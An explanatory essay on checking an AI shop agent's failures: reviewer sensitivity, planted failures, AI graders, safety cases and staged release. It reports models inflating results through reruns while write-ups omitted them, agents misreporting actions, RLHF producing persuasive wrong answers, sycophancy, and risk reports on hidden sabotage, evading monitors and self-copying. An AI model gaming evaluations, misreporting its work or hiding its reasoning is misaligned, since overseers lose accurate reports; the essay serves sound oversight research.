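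Training can make this worse. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. If the raters can't tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, the model learns to be convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that after models were trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval, their wrong answers to reading questions and programming problems were more likely to persuade human evaluators.

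For comparison, the researchers trained models that were rewarded only for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, their explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to answer "unsure". Human approval was therefore a poor measure of improvement, since either approval or accuracy could rise without a similar rise in the other.

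The models in that study are now old, and the 2026 trials with programmers and computer-using agents measured how well people check AI work but did not compare ways of training the model. The trials do show that people still confidently accept plausible mistakes, and training a model on reviewers' approval exploits that weakness. If the shop's developer trains its agent this way, the agent may learn to make a wrong edit sound like something the customer requested. The developer should therefore keep the reviews it uses for verification out of training, and compare reviewers' verdicts with the database where it can.

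### Reading the agent's own summary

Reviewers can save time by reading the agent's summary of what it did instead of the full transcript. At one minute each, 300,000 summaries would take 5,000 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for the transcripts. In the same 5,000 hours, reviewers could read 60,000 full transcripts. If they caught 60% of the failures in those, finding none would put an upper limit of one in 12,000 on the failure rate. Reviewers reading all 300,000 summaries would have to catch 12% of failures to reach the same limit.

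A reviewer who reads only a summary can't catch what it leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new method for training AI. Both made little progress, then repeated almost identical training runs so that one might score better by luck. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model.

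Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's omitted them. After Epoch AI excluded the inflated gains and adjusted for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers had invented, and Fable 5's achieved none. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer could therefore have checked every sentence and still been misled.

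Even a step-by-step log can mislead if it consists of the agent's own descriptions. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering a pizza reported adding three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The shop's reviewers should therefore see the tool outputs and database changes as well as the agent's messages.

Reviewers also need enough context to check somebody else's labels. Husain describes how Anthropic's evaluation tool showed him the number of conversations with each label and prompted him to identify any he would have scored differently. He couldn't tell without seeing the conversations, and he eventually had the tool build a web page where he could read and label them.

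### Planting failures to measure reviewers

The developer can measure reviewers' sensitivity by adding known failures to the transcripts without saying which ones they are. Airports do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Officers get immediate feedback after spotting one, and have to retrain if their monthly score falls too low.

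Suppose the shop plants 100 failures and reviewers catch 60. The 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity then runs from about 50% to 70%. A cautious developer would use 50%, which gives a limit of one in 50,000 after 300,000 otherwise clean reviews. The developer should also check sensitivity to each kind of failure separately. If the 100 include 25 disclosures and reviewers catch none of them, there is a serious gap that the 60% average doesn't show.

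Planting targets for reviewers to find can improve their performance as well as measure it. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, the students found more of the ordinary targets too. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share found rose from 68% to 76%.

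This benefit didn't extend to types of target that the researchers never planted. When students had to look for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. Planting wrong refunds may therefore not help reviewers notice disclosures, and planting disclosures to strangers may not help them notice disclosures within a household where two people share a name. The measured sensitivity also applies only to failures like the planted ones.

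The developer also has to keep planting failures for as long as reviewing continues. If one transcript in 100 contains a planted failure, a reviewer sees about one a day. Reviewers who know this will probably be more alert, so their score would overstate how well they do once the planting stops. They may also become too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their targets were simple letters, which people rarely mistake for anything else.

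### Second readers, specialists and shorter shifts

If two reviewers each catch 60% of failures and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. Reading all 300,000 transcripts twice would support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 84,000. That would take 50,000 hours, in which the same people could read 600,000 different transcripts once and support a limit of one in 120,000. A second reader is therefore a poor way to lower the limit, but makes more sense for sessions where one missed failure could do great harm, such as those in which the agent handled somebody else's address.

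Reviewers probably also tend to miss the same failures, because some are hard for anyone to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice and missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict. If the same were true of two of the shop's reviewers, together they would catch about 70% of failures instead of 84%. Two different people might do better than one person looking twice, but Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree on whether a second searcher reduces the problem with rare targets.

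Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level training in statistics judged whether analyses by AI agents contained major errors. Their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By contrast, two reviewers in *SecondChance* (2026) gave the same answer to all 60 questions about ten customer-service conversations. Those questions were much narrower, such as whether the agent had made any change without the user's explicit agreement. The reviewers had to count only the user's own words as agreement and answer "unsure" if the record didn't show the answer. The sample was very small and both reviewers helped write the paper, but the shop could easily adopt similar questions.

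Specialists help when general reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise a failure. Somebody from the shop's fraud team may recognise an impostor whom a general reviewer would mistake for a forgetful customer. But specialists are scarce and expensive, and the results for radiologists and security officers suggest that experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. The shop would do best to send them a small selection of outputs in which failures are fairly common.

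Shorter shifts might also help, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for rare or common targets and recorded how often their attention drifted. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This suggests that frequent breaks might help, but the experiment did not compare long shifts with short ones. An organisation that plants failures for reviewers to find could test this by checking whether they catch fewer in the last hour of the day.

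### What people notice that metrics miss

Reviewers can object to things that nobody thought to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on each of two research questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published on. The agents completed all the engineering, so they would have scored highly on a checklist that covered only working code. Those researchers rejected both resulting papers, partly because the agents had misjudged what was worth publishing and failed to abandon dead ends.

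Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap when Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

A person who catches few errors may still catch important ones. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents. The human detected between 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors, often ones that took scientific judgement or a look at the plotted results to spot. The agents also corrected some of the human's mistakes, such as a wrong distance between the sample and the detector.

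Developers don't always act on such judgements. In 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update despite some testers' doubts. But reading transcripts is an efficient way to discover common problems. If the shop's reviewers recognise 60% of the failures they read, 500 random transcripts give them a 95% chance of noticing a problem that affects one session in 100. Reading them takes about 42 hours. The reviewers don't have to know beforehand what the problem is. One might notice, for example, that the agent keeps telling customers to throw away faulty kettles.

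## Using AI graders to extend human review

Once a reviewer notices that the agent keeps telling customers to throw away faulty kettles, the developer will want to know how often this happens across all 300,000 test sessions. People can't read that many, so developers use a grader, which is a program or AI model that labels each result as acceptable or a failure.

### How a grader works

An AI grader applies a written standard, often called a rubric. The shop's rubric might be "Fail the session if the agent told the customer anything about another person that the customer had not already supplied." The developer gives the grading model this rubric and one transcript, and the model returns a label, usually with a short reason. People then read the sessions it labelled as failures.

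Each grader should check for one thing. Husain complains that Anthropic's evaluation tool built him a grader that checked for four failures at once, even though ordinary code could have checked for three of them. If the shop leaves such checks to code, its AI graders only have to answer questions that require reading, such as whether the customer asked for an address change.

Large developers already depend on AI graders. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude's responses in safety tests before release, with human review as an additional check. OpenAI also used AI graders to produce all the rates in its simulated deployments.

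### Three failures among 3,000 false alarms

Suppose the shop's grader catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable sessions. At the tolerated rate, 300,000 sessions contain about three serious failures. The grader flags 2.7 of them on average, along with about 3,000 acceptable sessions. At five minutes each, people need about 250 hours to read the flagged sessions, and only about one in 1,100 contains a serious failure.

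Reviewing only the transcripts the grader flags is still well worth doing. If reviewers recognise 60% of the failures among the flagged transcripts, they and the grader together catch 54% of all failures. If they then confirm no failures in 300,000 sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 54,000. Reading every transcript would lower that limit only to one in 60,000 and would take 25,000 hours.

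For common failures, the developer can skip most of the reading and correct the grader's count instead. Let r be the share of sessions flagged, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate. The failure rate is then

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the agent is curt in 10% of sessions, the shop's grader flags 9.9%, and the formula recovers the 10%. The formula doesn't work for serious failures, so somebody has to read the flagged sessions. Chance alone typically moves the 3,000 false alarms up or down by about 55, which hides three real failures. If the developer assumes a false alarm rate of 1% when it is really 0.99%, the estimate is also off by about one in 10,000, ten times the rate the shop tolerates.

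The developer can reduce the reading by making the grader stricter about what it flags. Many graders can give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a session counts as a failure. These invented figures show the trade-off over 300,000 sessions, assuming that reviewers recognise every failure they are shown:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarm rate | False alarms | Reading time | Limit if no failure is confirmed |
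|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 15,000 | 1,250 hours | 1 in 97,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 3,000 | 250 hours | 1 in 90,000 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 25 hours | 1 in 70,000 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 30 | 2.5 hours | 1 in 40,000 |

Running more sessions can make up for lower sensitivity. To claim a failure rate below one in 100,000, the developer needs about 333,000 sessions at the medium threshold and 429,000 at the high one. The extra sessions cost about £9,500, but the high threshold saves about 240 hours of reading, so it is cheaper if an hour of review costs more than £40. However, a high threshold will probably miss the subtlest failures, and running more sessions can't compensate for a kind of failure that the grader never flags.

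*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company's AI graders reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. An upgrade to the grading model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse.

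MagicSchool rewrote its rubrics to fail only clear violations and chose a suitable model for each grader. For 16 of 21 graders, it also started running the model several times and flagging a result only if every run failed it. On 2,482 invented cases, false alarms fell from 3,978 to 45, while confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43. Some of the new rubrics fail a reply only if the violation dominates it, so they would pass a reply with a single leaked address. MagicSchool did not apply that rule to its most serious category, and the shop shouldn't use it for disclosures.

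### Checking the grader

The grader's false alarm rate is easy to measure because nearly all sessions are acceptable. People can label 1,000 random transcripts in about 83 hours and count how many of the acceptable ones the grader flags.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure because it requires a collection of real failures. If failures occur at the tolerated rate, the developer would have to search about 10 million sessions to find 100. If the developer uses the grader for this search, the collection will contain only failures that the grader can detect, so the measured sensitivity will be 100% whatever the true figure.

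Planted failures avoid this problem, as they do for human reviewers. If the grader flags 90 of 100 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 82% to 95%. MagicSchool planted between 12 and 79 severe cases per grader, and its revised graders caught them all. For the grader with 12 cases, Rohlfs and colleagues calculate that the true sensitivity could be as low as 73.5%. The test sets also left out borderline cases, so even the larger ones don't show how the graders handle subtle failures.

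The developer needs separate accuracy figures for a grader on each kind of failure, as with human reviewers, and also on each kind of data. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, 90% of a grader's flags were correct on one dataset and only 47% on another. Of its 112 false alarms, 95 concerned confidentiality, and in some of those the grader reported a leak that had not happened. By contrast, three of four graders in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them about 14 times as often. One grader's safety filter also blocked it from judging some responses, disproportionately those with violations. The shop should have a person review any session that its grader refuses to judge.

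Human labels contain errors too, which can make a good grader look bad. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested graders on answers whose labels recorded only whether they repeated one particular false claim. When people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, they found that none were actually false alarms. In 22 cases, the grader had found a real error of another kind. The shop's developer should likewise have somebody check each disagreement between grader and labeller against the database, although this won't expose failures that both missed.

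### Leniency towards familiar text

Anthropic warns against letting a model grade itself or related models. One risk is that the grader will favour their answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked models from four older open-weight families to choose the better of two answers. No model judged its own answers, but each gave its family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Familiarity may be the cause, since judges found each word of their own family's text about twice as predictable. Adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

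If AI judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar, hiding which model wrote each answer shouldn't help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias.

Other results are less clear. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that graders were lenient towards models from their own families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama slightly favoured models from their own families, but Qwen graded its own family slightly more harshly. The shop's developer can check for favouritism by having two unrelated models grade the same planted failures.

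### Mistakes shared with the agent

Mistakes the grader shares with the agent are more dangerous than favouritism. In the kettle session, the agent may have taken the customer's mention of her sister's address as a request to change her own. A grader built on a similar model may read the message the same way and pass the session.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models will accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

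p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share that both accept is 0.5% when their errors are independent and 5% when their errors overlap as much as possible.

When failures are rare, even a tiny correlation between the agent's errors and the grader's matters. Suppose the agent takes a wrong action in one session in 100,000, and the grader would mistake a wrong action for a right one in 10% of situations. If these errors are independent, one session in a million contains an undetected failure. If their correlation is 0.0095, the grader misses every failure, and the rate rises to one session in 100,000.

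Planted failures may not reveal whether the grader shares the agent's misreadings, because people wrote those failures. If half of the agent's real failures come from misreadings that the grader tends to share, and the grader catches 20% of those and 90% of the rest, its sensitivity is 55%. In that case, 300,000 sessions without a confirmed failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 55,000 instead of one in 90,000. Including failures from earlier versions of the agent in the planted set would help.

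Using another company's model as the grader may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, partly by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one such method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring the errors a particular pair shares makes more sense than relying on the models coming from different companies.

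They also propose a check that needs no human labels. For the shop, the developer could ask the grader whether "the customer requested this change" is true, and separately whether "the customer did not request this change" is true. A grader that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the test. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

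Adding more graders soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here it was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Many items were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors are debatable.

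In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 grader configurations still outperformed every individual grader, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. But replacing some of the graders with a different kind of program may not add much independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically for such decisions tended to make mistakes on the same cases as language models. This overlap may also grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

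### Critiques for human reviewers

A model can also write a critique for a person to check. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out problems in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. It also reported more nonexistent bugs than they did.

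Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. Their reviews were about as complete as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted the model's comments but added their own less often, so on this task they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

Newer trials at Google DeepMind show a person and an AI doing better together than either did alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested people and an AI on 1,918 factual sentences from the company's Gemini model:

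| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the ones it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. People took over the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less. On these sentences, the people's majority judgement was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

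When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right but worse if it was wrong. Showing people only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. But after people had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

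The shop could apply this by showing reviewers the suspicious sentence beside the customer's record, without the grader's verdict. Showing reviewers only the sessions graded with low confidence would be riskier, because nobody would read the failures the grader passed with high confidence.

People and AI tend to notice different things when they review scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of published papers. The scientists judged that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Adding an AI to a human panel therefore brings in new criticisms, but reviewers on an all-AI panel repeat each other more often.

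*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similar opinions from an AI conference. Participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, but 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. None of these trials involved failures as rare as the shop's, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a grader and reviewers would do together on its transcripts.

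### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader can read that too. This is most useful for detecting dishonesty. If the shop's agent tells a customer that it has contacted the courier when it hasn't, the tool log shows that the statement was false, but only the reasoning is likely to show whether the agent knew it was false.

The graders that check for dishonesty in OpenAI's simulated deployments read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that developers could lose this evidence if future models reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to hide their intentions.

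A grader that relies on the reasoning would then miss failures, and the developer couldn't tell this from its results. Suppose the grader catches 90% of the agent's lies when the reasoning reveals them and 30% when it doesn't. If the reasoning omits the key step in half the cases, the grader catches only 60% overall. The developer would see fewer flags and might conclude that the agent had become more honest.

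Planted lies won't reveal the drop if whoever wrote them also wrote out the reasoning in full. The developer can have the grader assess each planted lie with and without the reasoning to measure how much the grader depends on it. Wrong refunds and unrequested edits are less of a worry, because they leave a record in the database whatever the agent writes.

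## Deciding whether and how to release

Because the grader and reviewers together catch 54% of failures, the developer's 300,000 clean test sessions can't rule out almost four serious failures a day, and the shop tolerates two. Another 256,000 clean sessions would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 100,000, but the shop would have to wait for them, and there might be better uses of the time. Somebody has to decide whether to release the agent now, test it further, or release it to fewer customers or with fewer powers.

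### Weighing harm against benefit

The usual starting point is the expected harm:

expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × harm per failure

At the tolerated rate, the shop has two serious failures a day. If both are wrong refunds of £50, and correcting each costs another £50, the harm is £200 a day. If the agent saves 40p a session compared with human staff, the benefit is £80,000 a day, or 400 times the harm.

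Dividing the benefit per session by the harm per failure gives a break-even failure rate, at which the harm would cancel out the benefit. The rule of three gives the number of clean sessions needed to show that the agent is below it. The amounts of harm here are invented:

| Failure | Harm per failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund, later corrected | £100 | 1 in 250 | 750 |
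| Address given to a stranger | £2,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| All customer records destroyed for good | £500 million | 1 in 1.25 billion | 3.75 billion |

For refunds, the shop could accept a failure rate much higher than one in 100,000 and still benefit overall. Its customers might object to that rate, but the failures would do nobody lasting harm.

The break-even rate for addresses is much harder to defend. The £2,000 figure assumes that one disclosure in 1,000 leads to a death and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. At one disclosure in 5,000 sessions, the agent would give out 40 addresses a day and cause about 15 deaths a year, yet the calculation would still break even. The shop would keep the savings while people who never agreed to the risk died. Even at the shop's tolerated rate of one serious failure in 100,000 sessions, there would be about seven deaths in ten years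 if every failure were a disclosure. The shop therefore needs separate limits, because this rate is comfortable for refunds but unacceptable for addresses.

Averages also mislead when a failure can happen only once. At the break-even rate for destroying all the records, the shop would have almost a 6% chance of losing them each year, and if that bankrupted the shop, the savings would end too. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would have an 86% chance of losing them on the first day. Collecting 3.75 billion clean sessions would take 51 years of the shop's traffic. The developer should instead make this failure impossible by denying the agent permission to delete records and keeping the backups out of its reach.

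Whether a failure is reversible depends partly on how soon somebody notices it. A customer who doesn't receive a refund will probably complain within days. But if the agent overwrites two correct addresses a day with wrong ones, and each error goes unnoticed for three months, the database will contain about 180 wrong addresses by the time the first is noticed, and some parcels will already have gone to the wrong house.

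Delaying release by a week costs the shop £560,000 in lost savings. If a week of extra testing has a 2% chance of revealing a fault, the delay is worth it only if that fault would have cost more than £28 million. Wrong refunds are unlikely to cost that much, because the gate caps refunds at £100,000 a day, so the fault would have to go unnoticed for 280 days. A fault that discloses addresses could easily justify the delay. The decision depends heavily on the 2% figure, which is a guess.

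### Setting out the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones so that a critic can see which evidence supports each claim and what would follow if that claim were false.

The shop's main claim might be that the agent will seriously fail in no more than one session in 100,000. That claim depends on at least five others:

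- The gate and the customer keys work as designed.
- The test sessions resemble real ones.
- Reviewers and graders catch at least 54% of failures.
- The version going live is the one that the developer tested.
- Fraudsters won't change their behaviour once the agent is live.

If the developer is 95% sure of each of the five claims and its doubts are unrelated, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true. A report of 300,000 clean sessions would not show this lower combined confidence. Writing down the last claim is also useful because the claim then looks much less than 95% certain.

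Anthropic has published some of the most detailed risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was its first attempt, described as practice for obligations the company might later place on itself. The report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not fully negligible. Its 186-page successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August and covers models in use up to 15 July. One part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model secretly sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

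Anthropic's argument has the same form as the shop's sum. It divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that would appear in many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown problems that appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each, the risk is the probability that the problem exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. Eight claims support the argument:

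| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Models probably can't do much in secret | In tests, they are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little harm | The bad behaviour seen so far seems to come from models trying to finish their tasks |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately training misaligned ones, a review of the training, and alignment tests |
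| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment will do little harm | Similar evidence, with less confidence |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would need several attempts, and staff would probably notice one |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment | Similar safeguards, with much less confidence |
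| 7. The list of dangers is sufficient | Anthropic considered eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe |
| 8. The risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | A hidden flaw would be hard to plant, and few people would have a motive |

The first claim matters most because several others depend on it. Suppose a model needs ten attempts to do serious harm. If Anthropic has a 20% chance of noticing each attempt, it has an 89% chance of noticing at least one. If the model can choose moments when nobody is likely to notice, and the chance per attempt falls to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. Claim 5 would then fail along with claim 1, and the lack of evidence for hidden misalignment would support claims 3 and 4 much less.

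Anthropic admits four limitations: models may be better at acting in secret than it believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. All four could make a bad model look good in tests, so running more of the same tests wouldn't resolve these limitations.

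Together, the claims would support a rating of "very low", the rating Anthropic gave in February. Anthropic now chose "low" because of its remaining uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited its models' recent break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

Those incidents are also a good argument against claim 5. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic didn't notice its tests had access to the internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. thezvi also doubts claim 6, since nobody is working to contain misalignment that everybody has missed. The objection to claim 7 seems the strongest. If Anthropic names eight dangers and builds defences against them, its success is weak evidence about a danger it hasn't named. Still, thezvi accepts the overall rating of "low" and regards the report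 as moderately good news, partly because Anthropic disclosed problems it could have kept quiet.

Even a sound argument fails if a safeguard it relies on isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The shop could make the same mistake by proving that its gate works and then connecting its telephone agent to the payment system by a route that bypasses the gate. Somebody should check every route before release and keep checking afterwards.

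The formula for expected harm needs a figure that can be multiplied by the number of uses, so a rating of "low" can't go into it. Anthropic's case is more useful for locating disagreements. A critic who thinks that models can already act in secret knows which tests to challenge, and can work out which other claims would be wrong if the critic is right.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer first releases the system to a few users or with limited powers, monitors it, and expands the release only if it performs well enough. If the agent has a serious failure once in 1,000 sessions, releasing it to everyone would cause 1,400 such failures in the first week. Releasing it to 1% of customers would cause 14, enough for the developer to see that something is badly wrong.

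A small stage reveals much less about an agent that fails at roughly the tolerated rate:

| Share of traffic | Sessions a day | Days per failure, at 1 in 100,000 | Clean days needed to claim 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 150 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 200,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the shop runs the 1% stage for two weeks and sees no failures in 28,000 sessions. An agent that failed five times as often as the shop tolerates would still have about a 25% chance of producing that record. Keeping the stage small limits the damage a bad agent can do, but it also limits the evidence the shop collects. The times in the last column assume that the shop notices every failure. If it noticed only 54% of them, those times would be almost twice as long.

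Peter Bishop and colleagues have worked out a formal version of this for driverless cars. Salako and Muhammad (2026) call it "confidence bootstrapping" in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The developer uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the lowest plausible chance that the system will get through a limited future period without a failure. If that chance is high enough, the system operates for that period only. The record from that period then supports a longer one.

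A simplified calculation shows how this might work for the shop. Suppose its engineers are 90% confident that the customer keys make it impossible for the agent to open a stranger's record. In the other 10% of cases the keys have a flaw that exposes records at some unknown rate. Let n be the number of clean sessions so far and m the number in the next stage. If a flawed system would fail in a share x of sessions, the chance that the next stage is also clean is

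[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)ⁿ]

The developer doesn't know x, so it uses whichever value makes this chance smallest. A very high x is not the worst case, because the flaw would already have shown itself. Nor is a very low one, because the flaw would probably stay hidden through the next stage as well. The worst case lies in between, and the result depends only on how long the next stage is compared with the record so far:

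| Length of next stage | Lowest chance that it is clean |
|---|---|
| 29% of the record so far | 99% |
| The same as the record | 97.4% |
| Ten times the record | 92.7% |

If the shop wants at most a 1% risk of any such disclosure in each stage, 300,000 clean test sessions justify a first stage of about 87,000 live sessions, which would take nearly nine days at 5% of traffic. If those are also clean, the next stage can have about 112,000 sessions. After 11 clean stages, the next could cover a full week of normal traffic.

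This is more disciplined than expanding whenever the team feels comfortable, but it still relies on the prior confidence of 90%. If that confidence is 50%, the chance that a stage as long as the record would be clean drops from 97.4% to 83%. The calculation also assumes that test sessions are equivalent to live ones and that customers in the early stages are typical of later ones. Fraudsters may ignore an agent that handles 1% of traffic and target it once it handles all of it.

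The record also needs to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes each mistake twice. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell whether the car had braked needlessly four times or missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can make unreliable software look acceptable even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A shop that logs only "complaints" has the same problem, since four complaints could be four slow refunds or four disclosed addresses.

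### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small release stage is useful only if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

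Before release, OpenAI put the update through automated tests of abilities and behaviour, safety tests, and hands-on sessions with experienced staff, then tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

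The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's vague unease. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The small trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because one of its main measures was users' approval, which training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on that measure. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the problem. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on a score chosen in advance.

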